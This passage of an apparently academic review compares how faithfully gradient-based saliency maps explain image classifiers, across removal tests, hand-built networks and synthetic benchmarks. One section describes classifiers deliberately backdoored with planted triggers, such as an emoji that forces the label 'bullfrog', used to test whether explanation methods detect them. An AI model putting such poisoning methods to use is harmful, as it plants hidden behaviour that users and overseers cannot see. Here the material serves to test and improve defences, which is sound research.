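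The gradient is still correct, since the output would rise if x2 changed from 0 to 1. Shah and colleagues agree that such counterfactual responses are natural in hindsight, but point out that someone reading the map would conclude that the square pattern had influenced the prediction. Leakage shows that sensitivity and contribution can differ after ordinary training, not only in functions constructed to illustrate the difference.

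Multiplying by the input fixes the two-pixel case, because Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients both give (1, 0). It helps less when the irrelevant area isn't blank. On BlockMNIST, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop, SmoothGrad and layer-wise relevance propagation all highlighted the square too. Occlusion also highlighted it without using gradients, so the leakage is not a fault of the backward pass. With adversarially trained networks, the leakage disappeared for all of these methods.

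### The grain in gradient maps

Raw gradient maps look speckled, and researchers disagree about whether the speckle is noise. Muzellec and colleagues think most of it is, and traced much of it to max-pooling. Suppose a pooling area contains the values 3, 5, 2 and 4. The forward pass keeps only the 5, so the backward pass assigns the whole derivative to the 5 and zero to the other three values. Average pooling would assign a quarter to each. Across an image, max-pooling produces a checkerboard pattern in the gradients. An untrained ResNet-50 had the same pattern, so it comes from the network's design. Replacing max-pooling with average pooling greatly reduced it.

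Their remedy, FORGrad, uses a Fourier transform to separate the broad patterns in a gradient from the fine ones, and discards everything finer than a cut-off. They chose the cut-off for each network and method by finding which value gave the best insertion-minus-deletion score on 1,280 ImageNet photographs. These are the scores for a ResNet-50 on 1,280 other photographs:

| Method | Original score (higher is better) | Score after filtering |
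|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 |

RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records the effect, was the best method overall. It scored 0.41 but took 626 seconds for 100 images, compared with less than a second for Saliency. After filtering, SmoothGrad came fairly close to RISE's score in about a thirteenth of the time, and Guided Backprop did so in about a ninetieth.

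A second measure barely changed after filtering. It checks whether the scores of random groups of pixels match the drop in output when those pixels are removed. Muzellec and colleagues attribute this result to a bias in the measure, having shown that random maps score higher on it when they contain more fine detail. Another removal measure could favour smoothness, because a smooth map deletes whole objects, while a speckled one leaves gaps that the surrounding pixels largely fill in. Muzellec and colleagues also tuned the filter to the score that improved.

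A test without deletion gives better evidence for the filter. It used the gradient to predict how the output would change when the image changed, then repeated this with the filtered gradient. The filtered gradient was almost as accurate as the original and far more accurate than a shuffled one, so the fine detail that the filter removes seems to add little to such predictions.

In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue instead that grainy maps are accurate, because ReLU networks respond abruptly to fine detail and sometimes rely on single pixels. A smoothed map would then describe a smoother function than the one the network computes.

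They measure grain by a map's average frequency, where a higher frequency means a finer pattern. They measure faithfulness by the gap between a method's average frequency and the plain gradient's, with a smaller gap counting as more faithful. On a small ReLU network trained on Imagenette, the plain gradient had an average frequency of 0.390 on their scale. SmoothGrad lowered it to 0.286, a gap of 0.104. Guided Backprop had a gap of 0.090, and Integrated Gradients only 0.007.

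This measure is circular, because the plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition. A small gap also does not show that two maps agree, because flipping a map from left to right moves its highlights to the wrong places without changing its average frequency.

Their experiment on the network itself is more informative. They replaced each ReLU with a smoother function,

SoftPlus(z) = (1/β)·ln(1 + exp(β·z))

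which approaches the ReLU as β grows. With β = 0.9, the trained network's plain gradient had an average frequency of 0.202, about half that of the ReLU network, without any smoothing of the map. The grain therefore depends on the function that the network computes, as they claim. As with adversarial training, however, this gives a clearer map of a different network.

Both groups may be right, but about changes of different sizes. The checkerboard from max-pooling correctly records the forward pass, which discarded three of the four values. But if the 4 in the example rose to 6, it would replace the 5 as the maximum, and the gradient does not reflect this. Deleting pixels makes such large changes, so a smoother map can predict the results better while describing the original forward pass less exactly. Satkiewicz and colleagues found the same pattern in their pullback study when they softened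 the gates of ReLU networks.

### Clues in the shape of the gaps

Retraining introduces a new source of error because, as Srinivas and Fleuret noted, the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. Suppose a perfect map highlights every stroke of a handwritten 1, and we paint those strokes grey. The grey area still has the shape of a 1. A new network can learn to recognize that shape, so its accuracy stays high, which lowers the map's score under ROAR.

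A test that keeps the top pixels has the reverse fault and can give an excellent score to a method that hasn't located anything. For example, a method could highlight the left half of an image whenever the network predicts "cat" and the right half whenever it predicts "dog". If we keep only the highlighted half, a new network can recover the original prediction by checking which half is blank.

In 2022, Rong and colleagues proposed ROAD ("remove and debias") to deal with this leak. It fills each gap with a blend of the neighbouring pixels and a little noise, which makes the shape of the gaps hard to detect. The filled images also look more natural, so the test needs no retraining.

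In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) object to changing the replacement value. Many methods explain an output relative to a baseline, such as a black image. If the map measures the effect of turning pixels black but the test blurs them, the test measures the effect of a different change. This objection is fair for Integrated Gradients, and it also means that no single replacement value is neutral between methods.

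### Negative scores

Cai and colleagues explain the poor results on ROAR differently. The test deletes the highest-scoring pixels first, so pixels with large negative scores remain until the end, although they may be very informative. For example, a patch of fur might raise the "dog" logit by 1 and the "wolf" logit by 3. The fur then lowers the probability of "dog" and gets a negative score in a map of that probability. After the other pixels are deleted, a retrained network can still use the fur to recognise the dog.

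They reproduced the original finding on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. On ROAR, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all did worse than random when 90% of the pixels were removed. When they instead kept only the top 10% of pixels and retrained, Integrated Gradients did best on all three data sets.

They then combined two tests into one score. The first keeps the highest-scoring pixels, and the second deletes the pixels with the largest absolute scores. In both, they retrain only the network's last layer, so that most of the original network stays as it was. The score is the area between the two accuracy curves, and higher is better:

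| Network and images | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Gradient × Input | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 26.01 | 39.48 | not tested | 72.48 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | −1.44 | 5.24 | not tested | 20.03 |
| EfficientNet-B0, STL-10 | −0.41 | 0.92 | not tested | 21.67 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2.84 | 9.58 | 13.04 | 21.50 |
| Swin Transformer, ImageNet | −5.02 | 14.43 | 2.14 | 3.31 |

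Retraining only the last layer improves on full retraining because it limits how much the network can switch to features it had not been using. It is also about 100 times faster when it uses a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training time.

The high scores for Integrated Gradients are less convincing than they look. Cai and colleagues expected it to win on theoretical grounds, and they take its win as a sign that their tests work. But they delete pixels by setting them to the same baseline that Integrated Gradients uses, which favours that method. On MNIST, Integrated Gradients also always gives the black background a score of zero, so none of its top 10% of pixels fall there, while some of the plain gradient's may. Han and colleagues had already found that methods using a zero baseline do best when the test sets features to zero.

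The Swin Transformer was an exception, where Integrated Gradients scored only 3.31, barely better than random. One of two suggested causes is cancellation. For f = (x1 − x2)², the output is 0 at (1, 1) and all along the straight line from (0, 0), so Integrated Gradients gives both inputs a score of 0. Yet deleting either one raises the output to 1. Adding noise to the points along the line raised the score on the Swin Transformer to 30.05.

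Negative scores explain part of the ROAR result, which fits the finding that squaring a single map improved it from worse than random to slightly better. They do not explain the DiffROAR result, because Shah and colleagues used absolute values.

### The choice of replacement value

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, September 2026) shows how much a deletion score can depend on what replaces the deleted pixels. The study tested maps for a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant". It included none of our six methods, but its results concern the deletion test itself.

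In one study, researchers deleted patches in 5% steps and replaced them with extreme black, extreme white or the darkest value in the scan. Their fourth option was attention masking, which removes a patch from the transformer's computation entirely, so it needs no replacement value.

| Ranking, scored by area under the deletion curve (lower is better) | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
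|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the ranking of the methods changes with what replaces the deleted pixels. The differences between the two best methods are well within the margin of error, so their order means little. HiResCAM's result is more worrying, because it looks no better than random with black patches but is clearly better with attention masking. Extreme black disrupts the network so much that even random deletion quickly lowers its confidence, which leaves little room for a good map to do better.

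The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans. The comparison is still valid, because a map can be faithful to a weak model, but the numbers may not hold for other networks.

Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025) are more critical in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*. They conclude from experiments across methods and metrics that existing evaluations rest on hidden assumptions and do not compare saliency maps fairly or meaningfully. The breast scan results support the claim about hidden assumptions but not giving up on comparison altogether, because Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout led the class-specific methods under all four kinds of deletion.

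### Rankings that optimise the score

A method can search directly for a high insertion score. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide an image into 64 regions and look for the combination that best restores the network's output. Earlier methods of this kind add one region at a time, choosing the one that raises the output most. Those methods already had the best insertion and deletion scores, and Gu, Wang and colleagues improve on them by starting from a better set of regions.

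The results are useful for some purposes. In a test on two models that answer questions about images, a single change to the picture, guided by the chosen regions, corrected 94% and 96% of a set of wrong answers. But a search that optimises a score will do well on it, so a high score is weak evidence that the ranking is faithful in any wider sense. For example, if either the face or the tail is enough to identify a dog, the search may return the tail even though the network relied on the face when it saw the whole photograph.

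### Removing words instead of pixels

Removal tests for language models delete words, which can leave sentences that no one would write. A gentler version deletes each word with a probability that depends on its score. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found that this version favours methods with high average scores, because these methods keep more words.

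Suppose one method gives three words the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09. The second scores are the squares of the first, so both methods rank the words identically. If each score is the probability of keeping the word, the first method keeps 1.8 words on average and the second keeps 1.26. The first may look better only because the model receives more of the text.

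Huang and Chan correct this by raising all of a method's scores to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. In the example, the two methods then get identical scores at every share. Huang and Chan repeat the test for many shares and plot the results.

They tested their own new gradient-based method on Llama and Mistral models, alongside Saliency, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and others. Their method did well when the test removed important words, but no single method was best when the test kept only those words. A map can therefore be good at finding words whose loss matters but not at finding a few words that are enough by themselves.

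Each test also had two versions. In one, the model recomputes its attention weights for the altered text, which shows what would happen if the words were missing. In the other, the model keeps the weights from the original forward pass, so only the content of the words changes. This version is closer to what effective weights describe, because it holds part of the network's routing fixed.

### Which results about the six methods survive

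The best-supported result from removal tests is that plain gradients do poorly. They had the lowest score of the methods that Muzellec and colleagues tested without retraining, and they did badly on DiffROAR with full retraining. Their score was close to or below zero on four of the five networks that Cai and colleagues tested by retraining only the last layer. These tests have different faults, so their agreement is hard to dismiss. The result applies to rankings of single pixels in ordinarily trained image classifiers, and adversarial training largely reverses it.

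SmoothGrad-Squared also outperforms classic SmoothGrad both with and without retraining, but the reason is less certain. Squaring prevents opposite gradients from cancelling. However, Hooker and colleagues noticed that deleting the pixels highlighted by SmoothGrad-Squared also removes whole objects, and this alone may explain its better scores.

Guided Backprop and Integrated Gradients rank differently from test to test. Both did worse than random on ROAR. Guided Backprop beat the other four unfiltered methods from our list on insertion and deletion, although sanity checks show that its maps largely don't depend on the layers that distinguish classes. A map can evidently score high on removal tests without explaining why the network chose one class over another. Integrated Gradients did best in most of the tests by Cai and colleagues, which used the method's own baseline, but it nearly failed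 on a transformer. Gradient × Input has had fewer tests, and its results also vary with the network.

FullGrad did best in its designers' removal tests, but they had chosen its processing with those tests in mind. Mehri and colleagues provide some outside support, since a variant of FullGrad clearly beat Gradient × Input when they covered image patches. The designers' ImageNet test tracked only the network's most confident class, so it could not reveal the weakness that Khakzar and colleagues later found by comparing FullGrad's maps for different classes.

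## Tests in which the correct explanation is known in advance

In removal tests, we infer which features mattered from how a network reacts to damaged images, but the damage itself can disrupt its predictions. We can instead design the network or the data so that we know which features can affect the output, then check whether a map highlights them. One such test used BlockMNIST, a dataset in which only the digit determines the class.

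The simplest case is a feature that cannot affect the output. If we add a third pixel with a weight of zero to the example network, its correct score is zero whether the map is meant to show sensitivity or contribution. For features that do affect the output, the correct score depends on which of the two the map is meant to show.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also distinguish the features that determine the label in the data from the features that the model uses. A designer directly controls which features determine the label, but faithfulness concerns the features that the model uses, and a trained network may not use a feature that its designers meant it to learn.

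### Disconnecting part of the image

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) arranged ImageNet photographs in two-by-two grids. In their DiFull test, each photograph passes through the network's convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, so the other three photographs cannot affect its class score. A saliency map's score is the share of its positive values that fall on the photograph being classified, so a uniform map scores 25%. The top-left and bottom-right photographs belong to the same class, for example dogs, which reveals methods that highlight every dog whether or not the network used it.

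Saliency, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop were all nearly perfect on VGG11 and an 18-layer ResNet. They were almost certain to pass, because the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero for every input, including the dimmed copies that Integrated Gradients uses, and Guided Backprop has no path to that pixel. SmoothGrad and FullGrad should pass for the same reason, apart from some blur where FullGrad enlarges its grids. Passing is therefore weak evidence, especially since Guided Backprop does well on this test despite doing badly on sanity checks.

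Failing such a test is more informative than passing it. When two photographs showed the same class and the logit was connected to only one of them, Grad-CAM highlighted both. So did Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, two related methods that use no gradients. All three methods give each channel of a late layer a single weight and apply it at every position. Suppose a channel that detects dogs has the value 4 on both dogs, and the logit's derivative with respect to that channel is 1 at the connected dog and 0 at the other three positions. Grad-CAM averages the derivatives to get 1/4, so it gives both dogs a score of 4 · 1/4 = 1. Gradient × Input multiplies the value by the derivative at each position, so it gives the connected dog 4 and the other dog 0.

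Occlusion also did well on DiFull, because covering a disconnected photograph does not change the network's output. RISE did poorly, because pixels in a disconnected photograph get credit when a random mask leaves them visible along with pixels that do affect the output.

In a second test, the grid pointing game, an ordinary network processes a whole grid of photographs, and a good map for a class should fall on that class's photograph. When Rao and colleagues applied the gradient methods to the pixels, positive scores were almost as likely to fall outside the right photograph as inside it. When they applied the methods to the last convolutional layer instead, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did about as well as Grad-CAM. Some of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage therefore comes from explaining only the end of the network.

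The correct explanation is less certain in this test, since every photograph can affect every logit. If a grid contains two breeds of dog, the network may use fur from one as evidence for the other. A map that highlights both dogs could then be faithful and still lose points.

On VGG11, Rao and colleagues greatly improved pixel-level Integrated Gradients maps by smoothing them with a wide filter, and the smoothed maps outperformed Grad-CAM's maps of the last layer. Smoothing helps because, in a ReLU network, the Gradient × Input scores in an area add up to what the area contributed given the gates, apart from biases. Averaging over the area therefore cancels neighbouring positive and negative scores that look like noise.

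Blurring also improved Gradient × Input on VGG11, but not on the ResNet or on VGG11 with batch normalisation. Rao and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation moves much of the useful information into the biases, which Gradient × Input leaves out. Integrated Gradients divides the biases' share among the pixels, which may be why blurring improved it on the ResNet too.

### A network with hand-set weights

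*AttributionLab* describes a network that reached 100% accuracy on artificial training images but used only the objects at the edge, although an object in the centre was also supposed to matter. A test that assumed the network used both would have given a faithful map a lower score. The researchers avoided this problem by setting a network's weights by hand.

Their main network has 17 layers and decides which colour covers the most pixels in an image of coloured patches on a dark grey background. A group of ReLUs outputs 1 if a colour value is exactly N and 0 for any other whole number. The network combines three of these detectors, one each for red, green and blue:

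C = ReLU(I_R + I_G + I_B − 2)

This is 1 only if all three match. Later layers count the matching pixels, so every pixel in a patch matters equally and the background does not matter.

The researchers scored each map by the share of its total attribution that fell on relevant pixels and by how fully it covered those pixels, and set a pass mark of 0.5 for the combined score. Integrated Gradients failed with a black baseline and passed when the baseline was the true background colour. Occlusion, which uses no gradients, was just as sensitive to the choice of baseline. LIME's result depended on how the user divided the image into regions.

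Passing this test is weaker evidence than it seems, because using the true baseline makes the background drop out of the map regardless of what the network does, just as the black pixels of MNIST did. Nobody knows such a baseline for photographs.

The same set-up also allowed a check on removal tests. The researchers gave the network unpredictable responses to unfamiliar colours, much as a trained network might react strangely to grey holes in a photograph. They then compared how insertion and deletion tests ranked the methods with the ranking based on the known answer:

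| Removal test | Rank correlation with the true ranking, unpredictable network | Predictable network |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |

The insertion test was worthless when unfamiliar colours disturbed the network, and not very good even when they did not.

### Removing parts of synthetic birds

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) measured what trained networks relied on. They rendered 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. To find out how much the beak mattered, they rendered the same bird without it and recorded how far the logit fell. The training images included birds with missing parts, so these test images resembled the training data in a way that a photograph full of grey dots does not.

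The tests used VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Five of the methods tested work with any of these networks: Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, RISE and LIME. Integrated Gradients had the best average score of the five. LIME found the relevant parts about as well as Integrated Gradients but was poor at showing their relative importance. Whether RISE beat Gradient × Input depended on the network.

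Taking absolute values made the Integrated Gradients scores slightly worse, mainly because the maps for different species became harder to tell apart. Hesse and colleagues suggest that negative scores help identify parts that do not belong to the species in question. For every method they tested, the size of the scores matched the measured drops poorly.

Those drops are occlusion scores, so the test defines contribution in a way that is known to work poorly when either of two parts would be enough. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that they treat parts as if the network processed each one separately. Using occlusion scores should favour RISE and LIME, which also work by covering parts of the image, yet Integrated Gradients still did better on average. This result counts against the view that gradients cannot explain predictions.

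In September 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended this approach to black-and-white images, tables and time series. They tested nine widely used methods and found significant limitations.

### Small shapes and rendered scenes

*AGOP as Explanation* (Katakam, 2026), which proposes a competing method, reports another comparison. It uses XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of 8-by-8-pixel images in which a four-pixel shape determines the class. The table gives the share of images in which a map's highest score fell on the shape.

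| Task | Random map | Saliency | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shape brightens fixed pixels | 9% | 67% | 58% | 70% | 0% |
| The shape multiplies the background | 7% | 30% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| The shape moves and rotates | 5% | 77% | 76% | 97% | 14% |
| Only a combination of values reveals the class | 5% | 21% | 33% | 20% | 0% |

Integrated Gradients was almost perfect when the shape moved around, but barely better than chance when the shape multiplied the background. On the multiplication task, its maps also overlapped with the shape less than a random map did. Katakam attributes this to noisy gradients that the method accumulates between the baseline and the input. Grad-CAM failed because its maps had an initial resolution of only 3 by 3 cells.

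On the last task, the table shows that SmoothGrad's highest score fell on the shape about seven times as often as a random map's. Katakam concludes from the overlap scores that every method fails on this task, which seems too strong.

These numbers reflect errors by both the maps and the network. The classifier had only 234 parameters and was right on 80% to 94% of the images, so it may not have used all four pixels of the shape every time, and the benchmark does not check whether it did.

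Katakam also trained an 18-layer ResNet to decide whether metal or rubber objects dominate a rendered scene. SmoothGrad had the best overlap with the objects, 0.179 compared with 0.130 for a random map, while Saliency (0.124) and Integrated Gradients (0.109) did worse than random. But SmoothGrad's highest score fell on an object in only 11% of scenes, compared with 16% for a random map and 28% to 29% for the other two. Deletion and insertion scores did not distinguish the maps, and those for Saliency, Integrated Gradients and the random map were identical to three decimal places.

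### Planted triggers

A designer can also plant a flaw in an ordinary classifier. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned ImageNet networks on images with false labels until certain triggers controlled the prediction. For example, a smiley emoji anywhere in a photograph made the network predict "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. Accuracy on normal images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

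The study used 16 methods to draw saliency maps for 100 images containing trigger patches, on a ResNet-50 and a VGG19. It then measured the correlation of each map, and of a simple edge detector's output, with a mask that is 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere.

Only Occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Saliency and four methods that alter the input beat it on average, by a modest margin. Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input and Guided Backprop did not.

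Casper and colleagues classify ten of the methods as gradient-based and six as based on perturbing the input. Five of the six perturbation methods beat the edge detector on average, but only one of the ten gradient methods did. This result comes closer than that of any other test with known answers to what we would expect if the objection were right.

Some of the difference may come from the scoring. Suppose a map gives half of the trigger's pixels a score of 1, the other half −1, and everything else 0. All of its nonzero scores fall on the trigger, but its correlation with the mask is 0. Taking absolute values raises the correlation to 1. Saliency normally uses absolute values and the other gradient methods keep signs, which would explain why Saliency did best among them. Occlusion covers a whole square at a time, so its maps are also smooth in the same way as the mask.

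An earlier analysis of this experiment used the average distance between map and mask instead of the correlation. Every method except Occlusion then did worse than a blank map almost all of the time. But a blank map is hard to beat on that measure because the trigger is small. A trigger of 64 by 64 pixels covers about 8% of a 224 by 224 image, so a blank map has an average error of only 0.082. A map that gives the trigger 0.5 and everything else 0.05 has a higher error, 0.087, even though it scores the trigger ten times as high as the rest of the image and has a correlation of 1 with the mask.

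*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* also uses planted triggers, because they make it clear which part of the image an attribution should highlight. This is true of the patch as a whole, but a network might respond only to the emoji's yellow color and not to its face. A faithful map would then match the mask of the patch imperfectly.

### Whether designed cases resemble ordinary networks

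Critics of these tests can object that planted features and hand-built networks are unlike anything people want to explain. This objection matters more for some tests than for others.

In the colour-counting network, the detector's response rises from 0 to 1 as a colour value goes from N − 1 to N, then falls back to 0 at N + 1. The target colour therefore sits exactly on a sharp peak, with a slope of 1 below it and −1 above it. Inputs to trained networks rarely fall exactly on such a corner, so a bad gradient map for this network would be weak evidence about gradient maps of photographs.

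*AttributionLab* argues that a single failure on a suitable network refutes the claim that a method is faithful for all such networks. That is correct, but few people need the universal claim, and Jacovi and Goldberg's point that faithfulness is a matter of degree applies here.

DiFull is unusual in a different way, because ordinary classifiers do not process the quarters of an image separately. Rao and colleagues also tested a more natural version, in which neighbouring photographs can still influence one another near their borders, and got very similar results. The result for gradients also follows from calculus, since in any network a pixel that is disconnected from the output has a gradient of zero. But this does not show whether the scores of connected pixels are right.

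The FunnyBirds images look like cartoons, but the results hardly changed when Hesse and colleagues added real backgrounds and textured parts, because the trained networks did not use the extra detail.

Planted triggers are probably easier to find than natural flaws. Casper and colleagues note that networks tend to learn planted triggers especially strongly, so a method that misses a smiley emoji is unlikely to find subtler flaws, and may miss them even if it finds the emoji. They also planted more natural flaws, such as training a network to label any picture containing a fork "cicada", but they tested the saliency maps only on patches.

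### Cues that nobody mentioned

Unlike the researchers in all of these tests, someone checking a medical classifier usually does not know where to look. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation with hand and knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it to other images made the network predict that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time.

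They then tested Saliency, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop. The table gives the SSIM between each method's maps of tagged images and an ideal map that highlights only the tag. An SSIM of 1 means the two maps are identical.

| Images and network | Saliency | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
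| Hands, ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knees, relies on the tag | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knees, ignores the tag | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dogs, relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, ignores the tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag strongly for networks that relied on it, but almost as strongly for networks that ignored it. On the dog photographs, Saliency's maps matched the tag better for the network that ignored it. Guided Backprop had the highest scores in every row, as one would expect from a method that largely redraws the image. None of the methods reliably revealed that a network depended on the blurred background.

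Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps of the two kinds of network on images without the tag, the only images an unsuspecting user would have. For hand X-rays, similarity was 0.75 for Guided Backprop and between 0.35 and 0.39 for the other three methods. They conclude that such a user could not tell from the maps that anything was wrong. The lower figures mean that the maps differed considerably, so they do not establish this on their own. But the gradient maps of any two separately trained networks tend to differ, and the user has no normal network for comparison.

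Two hundred people rated a dog classifier from 1 (definitely do not deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). When the classifier relied on a planted cue, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only its predictions and 3 among those who also saw SmoothGrad maps. The maps made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the classifier, and the SmoothGrad median was still 3 when people were told about possible cues. The median fell to 2 only among people who were told about possible cues and shown TCAV results. TCAV measures how much a class score depends on a concept chosen by the user, such as "hospital tag", and also uses derivatives.

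*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) had earlier found much the same gap between what the maps showed and what people concluded from them. The maps highlighted a planted background, but participants were unsure about the model and did not reject it outright. Neither result shows that explanations without gradients would have helped people more.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the information may be in the maps even if people cannot see it. For each of three cues, they trained 100 image classifiers that relied on the cue and 100 that did not. They then trained another network to tell from a single Integrated Gradients map which kind of classifier the map came from. They tested this network on maps from classifiers not used in its training, where guessing would be right half the time.

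| Cue | Accuracy on dSprites (simple flat shapes) | Accuracy on 3dshapes (rendered objects) |
|---|---|---|
| Small square | 80% | 100% |
| Vertical stripe | 83% | 99.6% |
| Noise over the whole image | 72% | 98.7% |

On 3dshapes, accuracy was at least 98% even for images that lacked the cue and did not belong to the class associated with it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in the saliency maps for these images that would alert a person.

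This is good evidence that the maps carry systematic information about what a network has learned. The detector could not have recognised new networks from maps of random noise, even noise that changed whenever a weight changed. But it was trained on 140 classifiers, and the researchers already knew whether each one relied on a particular cue. Someone checking a single network has no such collection and would have to guess the cue before building one.

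## Explanations built from what the forward pass computes

If gradients are unfaithful because a network does not use them to predict, explanations made from numbers it does use should be more faithful. Researchers have built several such explanations, mostly for other reasons, so we can test this prediction.

Many explanations built from what the forward pass computes start from class activation mapping, or CAM. A late layer of an image classifier produces small grids called activation maps, one per channel. In the simplest design, the network ends with one grid per class and averages each grid to get that class's logit. CAM enlarges a class's grid to the size of the image and displays it. Grad-CAM extends this to other networks by weighting each channel's map by its average gradient.

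### Weights from extra forward passes

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, replaced Grad-CAM's gradients with scores from extra forward passes. The method has six steps:

1. Run the network on the image and take the activation maps of a late convolutional layer.
2. Enlarge each map to the size of the image and rescale its values to lie between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply the image by each map, which dims the areas where that channel was inactive, and run the network on the result.
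4. Subtract the class score of a baseline image from each new class score.
5. Use softmax to turn these differences into weights that add up to one.
6. Multiply each activation map by its weight and add them up.

The third step takes one forward pass per channel, which means 512 passes for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16.

Wang and colleagues objected to using gradients because gradients measure local sensitivity. In one of their examples, Grad-CAM gave a weight of 0.035 to a channel that was active on an animal's head, and 0.027 and 0.021 to two other channels. But when the network was given only the area where each channel was active, its class score rose least for the area around the head. This criticism is fair if the weights are meant to show how much each channel contributes to the score, but it would apply even if the network computed gradients during every prediction.

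The Score-CAM paper tested the method on VGG-16 by keeping half of the pixels and measuring how far the class score fell. The average drop was 31.5%, compared with 47.8% for Grad-CAM. This test favours Score-CAM because Score-CAM chooses its weights by masking the image in a similar way. The paper left pixel-level gradient maps out of the test because they look so different from the maps these two methods produce.

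They did include gradient maps in a second test, which measured the share of each map that fell inside a box drawn around the object:

| Method | Share of the map inside the box |
|---|---|
| RISE | 36.3% |
| Plain gradient | 41.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 42.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | 44.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 48.1% |
| Score-CAM | 63.7% |

Score-CAM did best, but RISE, which also uses only forward passes, did worst. The boxes show where people see the object, so the test is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness.

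Score-CAM does not really meet the objection's standard either. Its activation maps come from the original forward pass, but their weights come from hundreds of other passes on dimmed images. The network did not use those weights to make the original prediction, just as it did not use gradients. The softmax step also makes every weight positive. If one channel raises the class score by 2 and another lowers it by 1, their weights are 0.95 and 0.05, so the channel that lowered the score still adds a little to the map for that class.

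### Statistics from the ordinary forward pass

SMOE Scale, the method that Mundhenk and colleagues designed for devices with little memory, needs no extra passes. At each position in a layer, it takes the activations x_1, …, x_r of all r channels and their mean μ, and computes

score = (1/r) · Σ μ·log2(μ/x_k)

The score is high if the activations are strong and uneven. If half the channels have an activation of 1 and half have 2, the score is 0.127. Doubling every activation doubles the score to 0.255. Activations of 2 and 3 give 0.074 because they differ less in proportion. For a ResNet-50, the method computes such a map at five depths, enlarges the maps and averages them. This adds at most about 1% to the computation of a forward pass, whereas a full backward pass adds at least 100%.

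Mundhenk and colleagues compared it with gradient methods by retraining networks on ImageNet. They added up the accuracies with only the highest-ranked pixels kept and subtracted the accuracies with those pixels removed, so a higher total is better:

| Method | On its own | With SmoothGrad-Squared |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.04 | 1.16 |
| Plain gradient | 0.04 | 1.41 |
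| SMOE Scale, all depths weighted equally | 1.15 | not tested |
| SMOE Scale, tuned weights | 1.30 | not tested |
| Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM | 1.37 | not tested |
| SMOE Scale multiplied by Grad-CAM++ | 1.44 | not tested |

SMOE Scale easily beat the plain gradient methods, but the plain gradient processed with SmoothGrad-Squared beat SMOE Scale. SMOE Scale also had some help, because the tuned weights came from earlier retraining tests that included ImageNet. Combining SMOE Scale with a method that uses gradients gave the best result.

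SMOE Scale produces the same map for an image whatever class the user asks about, so it cannot explain why the network chose "dog" over "cat". It still scores well here, much as Guided Backprop did on insertion and deletion.

### A classifier that computes its own map

Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, made a complaint about CAM that closely resembles the objection to gradient-based maps. They wrote that its scores "are not the quantities used by the recognition system", because the steps that produce the map are not part of the network's training computation. CAM uses no gradients, so their complaint is broader.

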